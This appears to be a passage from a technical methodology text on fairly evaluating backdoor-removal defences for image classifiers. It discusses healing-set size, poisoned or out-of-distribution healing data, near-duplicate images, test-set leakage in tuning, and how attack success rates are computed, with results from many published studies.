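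Xu, Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the size of the healing set, which was about fourteen times as large. The last column supports this explanation, because when they filtered only a tenth of the poisoned data, which would leave roughly 3,500 images, the defences did about as well as with 2,500 clean ones. The filter was the same in the last two columns, so it can't explain the difference between 25 and 35 successes.

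The number of updates might explain the result, as in the CIFAR-10 sweep. If each defence made the same number of passes over either set, the larger set gave about ten times as many updates. The filter also complicates the comparison with the 5% clean set, because it removes the images that the network learned fastest and can let some poisoned images through. The experiment doesn't compare familiar images with new ones, because both kinds of healing set came from the training data.

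### How much is enough

An earlier result suggested that removal could require a very large healing set. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) built a backdoor that can make a model assign an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, depending on the trigger. They poisoned 2,000 images, or 0.16% of the training set. Fine-tuning on 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 images, lowered the ASR only from 80.1% to 70.3%. This fine-tuning ran for 5,000 updates of 128 images each, or 50 passes over the healing set. They stopped any defence that lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. Within that limit, fine-tuning needed about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images, to remove the backdoor completely.

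Few defenders could check half a million images by hand. Even 1% of the largest dataset in the study is over 78,000 images. But the 40% figure applies to one attack, one defence and one limit on accuracy. Schneider and colleagues also doubled the learning rate for the experiment with larger healing sets, so the amount of data wasn't the only change.

At the other extreme, *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) removed a backdoor with a single clean image per class, but the network overfitted to those images and lost clean accuracy. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found a loss of accuracy with every defence it tested and gives the same explanation: a small healing set doesn't cover the full variety of the training data. A claim that a defence "needs" a certain amount of clean data is therefore incomplete unless it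 specifies the attack, the number of updates and how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose.

### What a holdout costs

If the dataset has a fixed size, holding out images for healing leaves fewer for the original training. Xu and colleagues measured, for another purpose, how training on less data affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. Clean networks trained on 90% of the data were 0.38 points less accurate than those trained on all of it, and those trained on 75% were 1.12 points less accurate. If the loss is roughly proportional for small holdouts, holding out the usual 5% would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points.

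This loss is modest, and accepting it guarantees that the healing set is new to the network. It affects the backdoored network and its control equally, provided both train without the holdout, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them. Healing also recovers some of the loss, since it trains the network further on the held-out images.

Large budgets are harder to hold out. A 20% holdout would leave 40,000 images for training, and a 100% holdout is impossible. If the experimenter trained new networks for each budget, the networks with the largest healing sets would also have the smallest training sets, and the same poisoning rate would mean fewer poisoned images. The experimenter can avoid this by holding out the largest budget once and taking the smaller healing sets from it. A sweep up to 100%, like Xu and colleagues', has to use the training data, so the results at its upper end apply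 only to defenders who have that data.

### When the healing set may overlap with the training set

Some defenders can obtain a clean version of the whole training set. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who downloads a model trained on a public dataset, and one who sends a dataset to a company for training and receives a backdoored network. Healing on the full training set, including the clean originals of the poisoned examples, uses only data that these defenders would have in practice.

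A strict split would understate what a defender with the original training data can do. In Xu and colleagues' sweep, fine-tuning with a 5% data budget removed one of ten backdoors, while fine-tuning on the full training set removed all ten. An experimenter who tested only a small holdout would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning fails for this defender. The split must therefore match the data available to the defender that the claim is about.

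| Defender | Suitable healing set |
|---|---|
| Downloads a model and has only a few examples of their own | A small holdout, removed before the attack |
| Downloads a model trained on a known public dataset | Any part of the published clean dataset |
| Outsourced the training | Any part of the clean data sent to the contractor |
| Trained on data that others had poisoned | The training examples that pass inspection |
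| Has new examples and part of the old training data | A mixture in the same proportions |

*PBP* (2024), a defence for malware detectors, allows for the mixture in the last row. Its defender collects a small clean dataset and adds a portion of the training data if available. Retention or privacy rules may prevent the defender from using the rest, so even the organisation that trained a model can't always heal it on the original data.

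A trainer with a poisoned dataset shouldn't automatically receive the clean originals either. If the attacker replaced the images before the trainer collected them, the trainer never had the unaltered versions. A defence that uses a sample from the published clean dataset would then use information the trainer lacks, even though the trainer has every example the network trained on.

Sha and colleagues found that a backdoor could survive ordinary fine-tuning even on the clean version of the whole training set. They had more success with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. The high rates remove the network's response to the trigger, while the low ones preserve its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR of a blended attack from 99.7% to 8.2% and left clean accuracy at 93.7%.

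A defender with a complete and trustworthy training set can also simply discard the network and train a new one, so healing is useful to this defender only if it takes less computation than retraining. Xu and colleagues trained their networks for 40 passes and healed them for ten, so healing on the full dataset took a quarter as many passes as retraining. An experiment that gives the defence all the clean data should report this saving alongside ASR and clean accuracy, and include a retrained network for comparison.

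## Healing data that are poisoned, unrepresentative or nearly duplicated

A healing set can pass a check for shared indices and still give a misleading result. Its images may carry the trigger, match the training data more closely than anything a real defender could collect, or have near-copies elsewhere in the experiment. When a researcher cuts every set from one public dataset, the defence gets images that are certain to be clean and come from the same source as the training data, but many defenders have neither advantage.

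### Poisoned images in the healing set

In an experiment, the researcher chose the poisoned images and can easily leave them out of the healing set. A trainer who suspects part of a dataset collected from the web has to pick the healing set from the same data, without knowing which images the attacker altered. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how a few poisoned images in the healing set affect backdoor removal, using a traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor, a poisoning rate of 5% and a healing set of 1,000 GTSRB images. Without a defence, the ASR was 97.4%.

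| Defence | ASR with a clean healing set | Poisoned images among the 1,000 | ASR with the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |

Eight poisoned images, less than 1% of the healing set, undid about four fifths of I-BAU's improvement, and thirty undid just over half of Neural Cleanse's. The experiment tested each defence against one attack at one level of contamination, so it doesn't show how many poisoned images either can tolerate.

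A poisoned image has the real trigger and the target label, so healing on it trains the network to keep the backdoor. Xu and colleagues made the opposite mistake by giving the defence the attacker's pictures without the trigger and with their correct labels. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both try to remove the backdoor by adding an estimated trigger to healing images that keep their correct labels. Zeng, Pan and colleagues attribute I-BAU's greater sensitivity to poisoned images to its adding the trigger to fewer images, so that a few poisoned ones can outweigh them. The original Neural Cleanse procedure would add the estimated trigger to 200 images out of 1,000. I-BAU's formula adds it to every healing image, so the explanation presumably refers to how the program applies the formula.

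A random sample of 1,000 images from a dataset with 5% poison would contain about 50 poisoned ones, far more than the eight that defeated I-BAU. Checking the images by eye helps, but not enough. Zeng, Pan and colleagues recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave them sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 poisoned by one of 16 attacks. When the attack changed both the image and the label, the inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average, which would leave about 11 in the set. When it changed only the image, they missed over 86%, which is close to guessing. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so inspectors might do better with larger ones.

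The automatic filters in the same study were unreliable too. One reconstructed a typical example of each class from the network and selected the images closest to it. Under a clean-label attack called Narcissus, all 100 of the images it selected for the target class were poisoned, whereas a random choice would have included 90 clean ones. Zeng, Pan and colleagues' own filter, Meta-Sift, searches for a division of the dataset in which a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A network trained on clean images will predict the wrong label for most poisoned ones, as judged by the labels in the dataset, so the part used for training should end up clean. They report that Meta-Sift selected entirely clean healing sets under a wide range of attacks.

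Filtering can still produce a usable healing set. Existing defences worked better overall on the large sets that Xu, Yang and colleagues filtered from poisoned training data than on a small clean set.

Even so, experiments with a guaranteed clean healing set are likely to understate the ASR for a trainer who has to select healing images from a suspect dataset. The guarantee is realistic for a user who takes and labels new photographs, because the attacker never handles those images.

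### Defences that don't assume a clean set

Recent defences avoid the problem in two ways, though both act before the final network is trained and so can't heal a finished one.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, point out that an inspection careful enough to certify clean images will also confirm some poisoned ones, which most defences throw away. Their defender starts with 22 verified images from the CIFAR-10 training set: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs, converts every image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The estimated probability that image *i* is poisoned is then

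$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where the sums run over the verified images, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between images *i* and *j*, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. A larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches. The defender removes every image that scores 0.5 or more and trains a network on the rest.

This lowered the ASR of four clean-label backdoor attacks from 91% to 13%, 90% to 27%, 94% to 34% and 94% to 46%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points in the first case and by at most half a point in the others. The remaining ASR is high, but the only competing method that did better on the last three attacks reduced clean accuracy to between 46% and 55%. In tests with attacks that use no trigger, Han and colleagues also found that the verified clean images should cover every class evenly. The filter wrongly removed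 about 180 to 220 clean images with even coverage and about 1,500 to 2,200 without it. They did not test attacks that change the labels, and the method works only if the defender has already found a poisoned image.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, need no verified images at all. Their method, HARVEY, relies on the observation that networks learn poisoned images more easily than ordinary ones. The defender deliberately trains a network to be as backdoored as possible and uses it to find the poison:

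1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 passes and select the half of the images that it fits best. Most of the poisoned images will be in this half.
2. Train a new network on the selected images, and train it to get the other images wrong. It keeps the backdoor and loses much of its ordinary ability.
3. Sort the dataset again. If the new network gives an image's label a probability above 0.5, treat the image as poisoned. Select the best-fitting half of these images and repeat from step 2.
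4. After the last round, many clean images of the target class are still in the poisoned pile. Use the network from the first round, which still has some ordinary ability, to recover them.
5. Train a final network on the clean images.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%, and the ASR stayed below 2% in every case. With the larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks, average clean accuracy was 93.56%, compared with 93.73% without a defence. Against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, the sorting left about 73 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the final training data, but the ASR was only 1.22%. A few poisoned images may do less harm to a network that starts without a backdoor than to a backdoored network that a defender is trying to heal.

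A trainer who still has the poisoned dataset can retrain, so a fair experiment for that case would compare healing with a defence such as HARVEY. HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training took 0.52. A user who has only the finished network cannot retrain this way and still has to find images for healing.

### Healing images from another source

When a researcher splits one dataset at random, the healing images come from the same cameras as the training images, with the same cropping and mix of subjects. It is still common to assume that healing data match the training data in this way. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for example, gives the defender a small reference set from the same distribution as the training data. A user who downloads a traffic-sign network may instead have photographs from another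 country, or pictures from the web without suitable labels.

Fine-tuning needs a correct label for every image, and a photograph of a teapot has no correct label among the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The method in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) avoids labels by using the suspect network as a teacher. The student is a copy of the teacher with some of its weights reset at random, from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the last convolutional ones. It learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on the healing images. As long as no healing image activates the backdoor, the student has no opportunity to relearn it.

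They applied this to CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor, using 14 networks for each. Tiny-ImageNet++ is their own selection of 20 small photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Source of the healing images | Number | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy | Highest ASR for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 97.18% | 92.74% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 3.74% | 91.59% | 9.86% |
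| Tiny-ImageNet++ | 20,000 | 9.71% | 91.99% | 22.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2,500 | 15.32% | 91.06% | 61.75% |
| GTSRB | 2,500 | 17.99% | 82.59% | 83.89% |

Even healing with images of traffic signs removed most of the backdoors from a network that classifies animals and vehicles, though clean accuracy fell by about ten points. But the averages obscure near-total failures on some attacks. With traffic signs, the ASR was 11.3% or less for five of the attacks but 83.89% for WaNet. Pang and colleagues suggest that simple round and triangular signs may activate a backdoor that responds to warping. With Tiny ImageNet, WaNet's ASR fell to 7.62%, but healing failed against the blended attack, whose trigger in these experiments was faint random noise. A researcher who tested only one attack could therefore have greatly underestimated or overestimated how much the source of the healing images matters.

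Adding more images from the wrong source can also make healing less effective. As Pang and colleagues increased the number of Tiny ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet++ pictures, the ASR rose for the three attacks with the faintest triggers. They suspect that some photographs from the web contain light noise resembling a trigger, which would accidentally contaminate the healing data. But when they fixed the total at 2,000 images, the ASR tended to fall as the pictures covered more classes.

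### Healing images made from the network itself

A user with no suitable photographs could try to recover some from the network, a technique known as model inversion. The simplest method starts with an arbitrary picture and adjusts its pixels until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class, but the result usually looks like noise. A better method trains an image generator on other public images, then searches only among pictures the generator can produce. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, used such pictures as healing data for I-BAU and compared them with real ones. They trained their networks on GTSRB signs and their generator on TSRD, a different collection of signs. One healing set was the whole TSRD collection, labelled by the backdoored network, and the others each had 20 images per class.

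The table gives averages over the eight attacks for which Chen and colleagues report GTSRB results. FRED is their own method. Before healing, the networks averaged 97% clean accuracy and almost 100% ASR.

| Healing set | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GTSRB training images | 97% | 5% | 10% |
| All TSRD images | 63% | 32% | 83% |
| Synthetic, adjusted pixel by pixel | 63% | 26% | 97% |
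| Synthetic, from the generator (GMI) | 88% | 22% | 48% |
| Synthetic, from the generator (FRED) | 93% | 7% | 22% |

Healing with TSRD images did great damage, even though they show traffic signs, as the training images do. Clean accuracy was 26% after healing against WaNet. Wrong labels probably contributed, because the two collections cover different signs and the backdoored network had to assign every TSRD image to one of its own classes.

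Generated healing images can look realistic and still work badly. Chen and colleagues tried a stronger generator whose signs looked almost perfect, but the average ASR was still more than ten times as high as with real images. They found two reasons. First, a single small change applied to all the synthetic images could make the network misclassify them. I-BAU looks for such a change as a substitute for the trigger, so it found this weakness instead of the backdoor. Second, the synthetic images produced large gradients, so training on them changed the weights a lot and made the network worse at its ordinary task. FRED therefore selects images that the network still classifies correctly after small changes and that produce small gradients.

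The second finding also bears on familiar healing data, because the real images in this comparison came from the network's own training set. The gradient was close to zero for 90% of them, which supports the expectation that familiar images protect clean accuracy. The real images therefore had two advantages over the others, since they were the right kind of picture and the network had already trained on them. New photographs of German signs might have done somewhat worse than the result in the first row of the table.

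Chen and colleagues tested whether images reconstructed from a backdoored network contain the trigger, which would contaminate the healing data again. They trained a detector to recognise triggered signs and ran it on 100 synthetic images per class from networks with several different backdoors, and it detected no triggers. When they poisoned half of the generator's own training data with one attack's trigger, the detector found that trigger in only 2% of the synthetic images. They also argue mathematically that a generator trained to equilibrium doesn't produce triggered images, though real training only approximates equilibrium.

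Synthetic images were most useful when added to real ones. On CIFAR-10, against an attack that varies its trigger from image to image, I-BAU with one real image per class left a clean accuracy of 52% and an ASR of 18%. Adding 20 synthetic images per class raised accuracy to 85% and lowered the ASR to 1%, slightly better than the 82% and 3% achieved with 20 real images per class.

*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) has the most complete design for testing how the source of the healing data affects the result. The researchers hold out 5% of the data before training and treat the result of healing with this held-out data as the best a defence can achieve. They then replace it with synthetic images, images with brightness changes the network never saw in training and, for CIFAR-10, similar photographs from ImageNet. Other experimenters could use the same design, since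 it needs only one backdoored network for all the healing sets. They should report each attack separately because of failures like those in Pang and colleagues' results.

A random split of one dataset therefore overstates how well a defence works for a user who has to collect healing images elsewhere. Depending on the attack, the error ranges from almost nothing to most of the measured effect. The result needs no such correction for a defender who has a sample from the original source. Conversely, accuracy on the original test set may understate how well the healed network works for a user who will run it on the same kind of pictures used for healing, such as images from one particular camera. An experiment can check this by testing on both the original test set and new pictures of that kind.

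### Near-copies in GTSRB

Near-duplicates can make the healing images too similar to the other data. In the ConFoc experiments, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava kept all images of a given sign together when they set aside validation data, but split the remaining signs image by image. A healing image and a poisoned one can therefore show the same sign, photographed from the same passing car a fraction of a second apart.

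The effect of near-duplicates on the result depends on the attack. In ConFoc the attacker added trojaned copies to the training set and kept the originals, so the network had already trained on clean pictures of every sign in the healing set. The healing images should therefore behave much like ordinary training images. Compared with new photographs, they probably make the defence look less harmful to clean accuracy, and they may make it look less effective against the backdoor. If the attacker had replaced the originals, a healing image could have been a near-copy of a clean original that the network had never seen. It might then have taught the network almost as much as the original, even though a check of the indices would have shown no overlap. In both cases the healing set is closer to what a defender with the training data would have than to what a user with photographs of other signs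 would have.

Splitting by group, as in the general procedure, removes this ambiguity because all pictures of one sign stay in the same set. ConFoc's test images came from the official GTSRB test set, which shows different signs, so near-copies between healing and test data didn't inflate its reported accuracy.

In Pang and colleagues' GTSRB experiments, the defences probably trained on labelled pictures of nearly every sign in the test set. Pang and colleagues divided the official test set into a part for healing and a part for testing, and gave each defence 2,500 healing images. The published test images are in shuffled order, so the natural way to divide them is at random. A random split would put about six of the 30 pictures of each sign in the healing set, and on average would leave fewer than one of the 421 signs out of it.

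The accuracy figures are consistent with this suspicion. On GTSRB, fine-tuning on labelled images raised average clean accuracy from 97.91% to 99.81%, eliminating about nine tenths of the errors. Fine-pruning, NAD, I-BAU and mode connectivity repair all reached at least 99.68%. On CIFAR-10, where near-copies are rare, the same five defences lowered clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues' own method, which uses no labels, slightly lowered clean accuracy on GTSRB with the same number of images. They attribute the other defences' gain to the labels. New labelled images would help somewhat even if they showed different signs from the test images, and only a split by sign could separate this effect from that of near-copies.

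The near-copies did not obviously help to remove the backdoors. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of 54.87% on GTSRB, compared with 21.31% on CIFAR-10. The error is therefore probably in the accuracy figures, which would be too high for any defender whose network will have to classify new signs.

### How common near-copies are

GTSRB is an extreme case of near-duplication because its makers recorded 30 pictures of every sign. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for near-copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets whose images seem unrelated. They trained a network on the training images and used its internal features to find the closest training image for each test image. One person then examined the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after finding 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

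| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a near-copy in the training set | 286 (2.9%) | 891 (8.9%) |
| Near-copies within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Total as a share of the test set | 3.25% | About 10% |
| Error of one network on the whole test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| Error of the same network on test images copied in training | 0% | 2.9% |

The counts include different crops or colour versions of one photograph, and pairs that an observer could tell apart only on a second look. The counts are probably too low. Barz and Denzler note that Recht and colleagues had estimated 8% for CIFAR-10. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) reports that many near-copies remain in Barz and Denzler's corrected test set, possibly because they examined only the closest match for each image.

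Barz and Denzler did not search for near-copies within the training set, from which most experimenters take their healing data. Their number can be estimated roughly by assuming that near-copies are as common there as between the test and training sets. In the CIFAR-10 partition described earlier, with 2,500 healing images, 4,500 trojaning images and 40,500 others, about 64 healing images would then have a near-copy in the data used for training, and about six would have one in the trojaning set. With Recht and colleagues' figure of 8%, these numbers would rise to about 180 and 18. For CIFAR-100, with the same set sizes, they would be about 200 and 20.

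By comparison, drawing the healing and trojaning sets independently would put about 225 identical images in both. Removing shared indices therefore matters much more on CIFAR-10 than removing near-copies, and six images in 2,500 are unlikely to change an ASR noticeably. The near-copies don't change accuracy on CIFAR-10 much either. When Barz and Denzler replaced the copied test images with new ones, the error of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 increase is large enough to matter when an experimenter claims that a defence lowers accuracy on that dataset by half a point.

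Other datasets are much worse. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) found that 35.6% of the 1,600 test images in a public collection of brain-tumour scans had a near-copy in the training folder. The researchers could trace 305 test images to a source that identifies patients, and 296 of them came from patients who also appeared in the training data. After they removed every test image with a known copy or a shared patient, fewer than half remained. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found near-copies in training for 35.2% of the test images in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents. The share ranged from about 12% for letters to 82% for specifications, so the overall average can hide classes in which most healing images have a near-copy elsewhere.

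### Finding the groups

Comparing file hashes, as in the general procedure, finds only identical files. Barz and Denzler found no exact duplicates between the CIFAR-10 training and test sets, so a hash check there would find nothing. Drawing a new random split doesn't help either, because it will still separate some pairs of near-copies. In RVL-CDIP, the validation set had almost the same share of near-copies as the test set, 35.4%, which indicates that they are spread throughout the collection.

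Where a dataset records the sign, patient or person in each picture, the experimenter should use that record to group the images. Otherwise the experimenter has to search for similar images before making any split. Barz and Denzler's method is a good start, but it should also cover the training images and examine several neighbours of each image. If image A matches B and B matches C, all three belong in one group, even if A and C look less alike. The experimenter can use an automatic similarity score to find possible pairs but shouldn't rely on it alone. In the brain-scan collection, a common method flagged 8,922 pairs, some of which were different slices that merely looked alike. Merging such images makes the groups larger than necessary, which leaves fewer independent choices for the healing set.

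If a large dataset has too many pairs to examine by hand, the experimenter can inspect only the healing set and remove any image that has a near-copy in the training or test data. For the CIFAR-10 partition, that would mean checking the neighbours of 2,500 images instead of 60,000 and replacing perhaps a few hundred at most.

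## Keeping test data out of healing and tuning

Near-copies of test images in the healing set accidentally leak a little test information. Healing on the test images themselves, or choosing a defence's settings based on its test results, leaks much more.

### Healing on test images

Suppose a backdoored network classifies 92% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. An experimenter heals it on 2,500 of them and then scores it on all 10,000. The healed network has memorised the 2,500 healing images and gets every one right, but it classifies only 91% of the other 7,500 correctly. Its score is

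$$\frac{2{,}500 + 0.91 \times 7{,}500}{10{,}000} = 93.25\%.$$

The defence appears to have raised clean accuracy by 1.25 points, although on new pictures it lowered it by one. In general, if a share *h* of the test images went into healing, the score is too high by

$$h\,(a_{\text{healed}} - a_{\text{new}}),$$

where the two terms in brackets are the network's accuracy on the healing images and on new ones. The error grows as the task gets harder. With a quarter of the test set in the healing set and an accuracy of 70% on new images, which is typical of CIFAR-100, it could reach 7.5 points.

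If the experimenter divides the test set before healing, with 2,500 images for the defence and 7,500 for scoring, both clean accuracy and ASR come from images not used to train or heal the network. The reported accuracy is then 91%. The accuracy before healing must come from the same 7,500 images, or the change in accuracy will partly reflect how the images were split.

### Choosing settings by the attack success rate

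Most defences have settings to choose, such as a learning rate, a pruning threshold or the number of passes. A defender can compare settings by their clean accuracy on a few images held back from healing, but can't measure the ASR without images that contain the real trigger. An experimenter has those images and can keep the setting with the lowest ASR. The experimenter has then used test data to choose the healed network, even though the defence never trained on any test images.

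*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) reports results that we can use to calculate how much this helps. It tested fine-tuning at two learning rates on CIFAR-10 networks with six backdoors, using 500 healing images and averaging five runs. The lower rate was enough for three of the attacks, leaving an ASR below 2%, but it left an ASR of 47% on the blended attack. The higher rate worked better on the other three attacks but reduced accuracy more on all six. The first two rows below are the paper's averages, and the third is calculated from its results for an experimenter who uses the lower rate only where it is enough.

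| Learning rate | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for every attack | 90.5% | 12.4% |
| 0.02 for every attack | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Chosen for each attack by its ASR | 88.9% | 2.8% |

Choosing the rate by ASR recovers almost two points of accuracy compared with using the higher rate throughout, and it slightly lowers the ASR. A defender who doesn't know which attack is present can't make that choice.

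### The pruning threshold in BackdoorBench

Wu and Wang introduced adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which gives each neuron a score between 0 and 1 and deletes those that score below a threshold. They used a threshold of 0.2 against all six attacks in their main comparison. BackdoorBench's version of ANP instead tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on the test set among those that change clean accuracy by less than a tenth of its original value.

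Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this rule without training anything new, because every ANP run had saved its results for all the thresholds. They applied a second rule that a defender could follow: prune as much as possible within the same limit on clean accuracy. The table shows how much clean accuracy the clean control models lost to ANP under each rule, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

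| Attack | Points lost, lowest test ASR | Points lost, most pruning | Backdoors removed under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.49 (0.39 to 4.60) | 6.44 (5.11 to 7.77) | 11 of 11 |
| WaNet | 1.78 (0.52 to 3.04) | 6.79 (5.88 to 7.71) | 8 of 8 |

Before running the analysis, Xu and colleagues predicted that the two rules would agree to within a point on BadNets, but the rules differed by 3.95 points. On the seven other attacks they examined, the controls did worse under the second rule on five, and both rules gave the same threshold on two.

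The rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on backdoored networks, but in only 35 of 110 on the controls. A control has no backdoor, so its ASR is low at every threshold and varies mostly by chance. The lowest ASR can easily occur at a threshold that deletes hardly any neurons, which makes ANP look almost harmless to a clean network.

This distorts any comparison between the two kinds of network. Under BackdoorBench's rule, the WaNet controls were 4.95 points more accurate than the healed backdoored networks, which could be mistaken for damage from the poison. Under the second rule the difference was −0.11 points, with an interval from −2.05 to 1.82, so nearly all of the apparent damage came from how the threshold was chosen.

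The higher figures aren't ANP's true accuracy loss either, since they depend on the accuracy limit. Under BackdoorBench's limit, a network that starts at 93.7% can fall to about 84.3%, and the second rule prunes as far as the limit allows. In their own code, Xu and colleagues gave ANP a limit of two points. It then removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 networks and left an average ASR of 51%. Those networks came from a different training recipe, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. But unlike an experimenter who selects by test ASR, a defender has to choose between a loose limit, which lowers accuracy, and a strict one, which may leave the backdoor in place.

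Both rules also use clean accuracy on the test set. This is a smaller leak because a defender can estimate clean accuracy from other clean images, though less precisely.

### Choosing settings without the test set

The simplest alternative is to divide the healing set. With 2,500 images, the defender could heal on 2,000 and use the other 500 to compare settings. The defender should fix the rule for picking a setting in advance, for example "the strongest setting that loses less than two points of clean accuracy". The experimenter then scores the chosen network once on the test set.

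With 500 images, the standard error at 92% accuracy is about 1.2 points, so the defender could easily misjudge a two-point limit. Testing the network on the same 500 images before and after healing reduces the error in the comparison, because most images get the same answer both times. A healing set of 50 images leaves almost none for choosing settings, so the defence has to use values fixed beforehand.

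A separate validation set is more precise, but it requires the defender to have more clean data. A defence that heals on 5% of the training data and chooses its settings on another 5% uses 10% of the training data in total. In the ConFoc traffic-sign experiment, the validation set had about 3,900 images and the smallest healing set about 1,200. If the experimenters used the validation images to choose between healed networks, the defence used more than four times as much clean data as the smallest healing set contained.

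A defender can also choose settings using a known attack, by planting a backdoor in a separate network, finding settings that remove it, and applying them to the suspect network. This needs no information about the real trigger. An experiment can include this step as long as its trigger differs from the one in the final test. However, settings for one attack may not suit another. In Wu and Wang's results, the lower learning rate was sufficient against an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, but it left the blended backdoor active on almost half of the triggered images. A defender who had tuned on the first attack would therefore have chosen a rate too low for the second.

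### Default settings

Abad and colleagues did no tuning. They found that most defence papers used settings found by experiment and gave no clear way to choose them in an unfamiliar situation, so they ran every defence with the defaults in its official code. They consider this the only fair and realistic policy, but admit that it probably made several defences perform worse than they could have.

Their ImageNet results show how large that penalty might be. I-BAU reduced average clean accuracy to about 2% or less at every poisoning rate, including zero, and NAD reduced it to 0.1%, though NAD kept more than 60% on CIFAR-100. These methods may be unable to handle a large dataset, or their defaults, which suit small images, may be wrong for it, and we can't tell which from an experiment that uses only the defaults.

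Default hyperparameters can also leak information about the test data from the original experiments into later ones. If a defence's default learning rate was chosen by test ASR on CIFAR-10, later experiments that use this default on CIFAR-10 benefit from that choice. This could be common, since about 73% of the defences in the survey were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. Testing the defaults on a dataset not used in the original experiments removes most of the advantage.

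When researchers do tune, Abad and colleagues recommend tuning every defence with equal effort. Researchers usually know a new method better than its rivals and have more reason to keep adjusting it, so they need to plan for equal effort, for instance by trying the same number of settings for each defence.

### Selection in the ConFoc experiments

The ConFoc comparison did not treat the defences equally. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava healed each backdoored network in up to ten ways: on the healing set alone, with content images added, and with both content images and one to eight styles added. They then reported the best result for each attack and healing-set size. These best results used one to six styles. They also had several networks to choose from for plain retraining, but not for Neural Cleanse.

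They do not say which images they used to pick the winners. If they used the test set, the reported scores are somewhat too high, because the best of ten scores is partly luck. For a network with a true accuracy of 97%, the accuracy measured on their 430 traffic-sign test images has a standard error of 0.8 points. If ten equally good networks made independent errors, the best would score about 1.3 points above their average. The real advantage would be smaller, because all ten networks were tested on the same images and probably misclassified many of the same ones.

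Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava found no relationship between the size of the healing set and the best number of styles. They suggest that some combinations of content and style add noise to the training data. The same pattern would appear if the number of styles hardly mattered and the best number was due to chance. A defender could avoid tuning the number of styles by fixing it at, say, four, and an experimenter could report the result for that fixed number beside the best one.

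Neural Cleanse was given the real trigger for both BadNets and the square on the faces, so only the watermark result shows how well it works with a trigger it reconstructed. On watermarked inputs, it still scored slightly higher than ConFoc with the two larger healing sets, so access to the real triggers can't fully explain its good results on faces.

A baseline that uses the true trigger is useful if the experimenter says so and adds a second run with the reconstructed trigger. The second run shows how much of the result a defender could expect.

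### Images that already belong to the target class

The ASR should leave out triggered images that already belong to the target class, and the error from including them is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the target class's share of the test set and $a_t$ the share of its triggered images that the network still assigns to it. The measured rate is then

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-q)\,\text{ASR} + q\,a_t .$$

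On CIFAR-10, *q* is 0.1. A perfect defence has an ASR of zero and classifies every image correctly, so its measured rate is 10%. It would fail the 5% limit that Xu and colleagues use for a successful removal.

| Real ASR | Measured rate with the target class included, if $a_t = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 55.0% |
| 5% | 14.5% |
| 0% | 10.0% |

Counting target-class images barely changes the ASR before the defence, when the experimenter checks that the attack works, and inflates it most after a successful defence. The error is larger on datasets with fewer classes. With equally large classes, a perfect defence would have an ASR of 2.3% on 43 classes, 1% on 100 classes and 0.1% on 1,000, so the results of two papers that differ on this point differ most on CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes. Wu and Wang remove the target class before computing the ASR for this reason. For attacks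 that shift every class to a different one, they keep all the images, because no image has its own class as the target.

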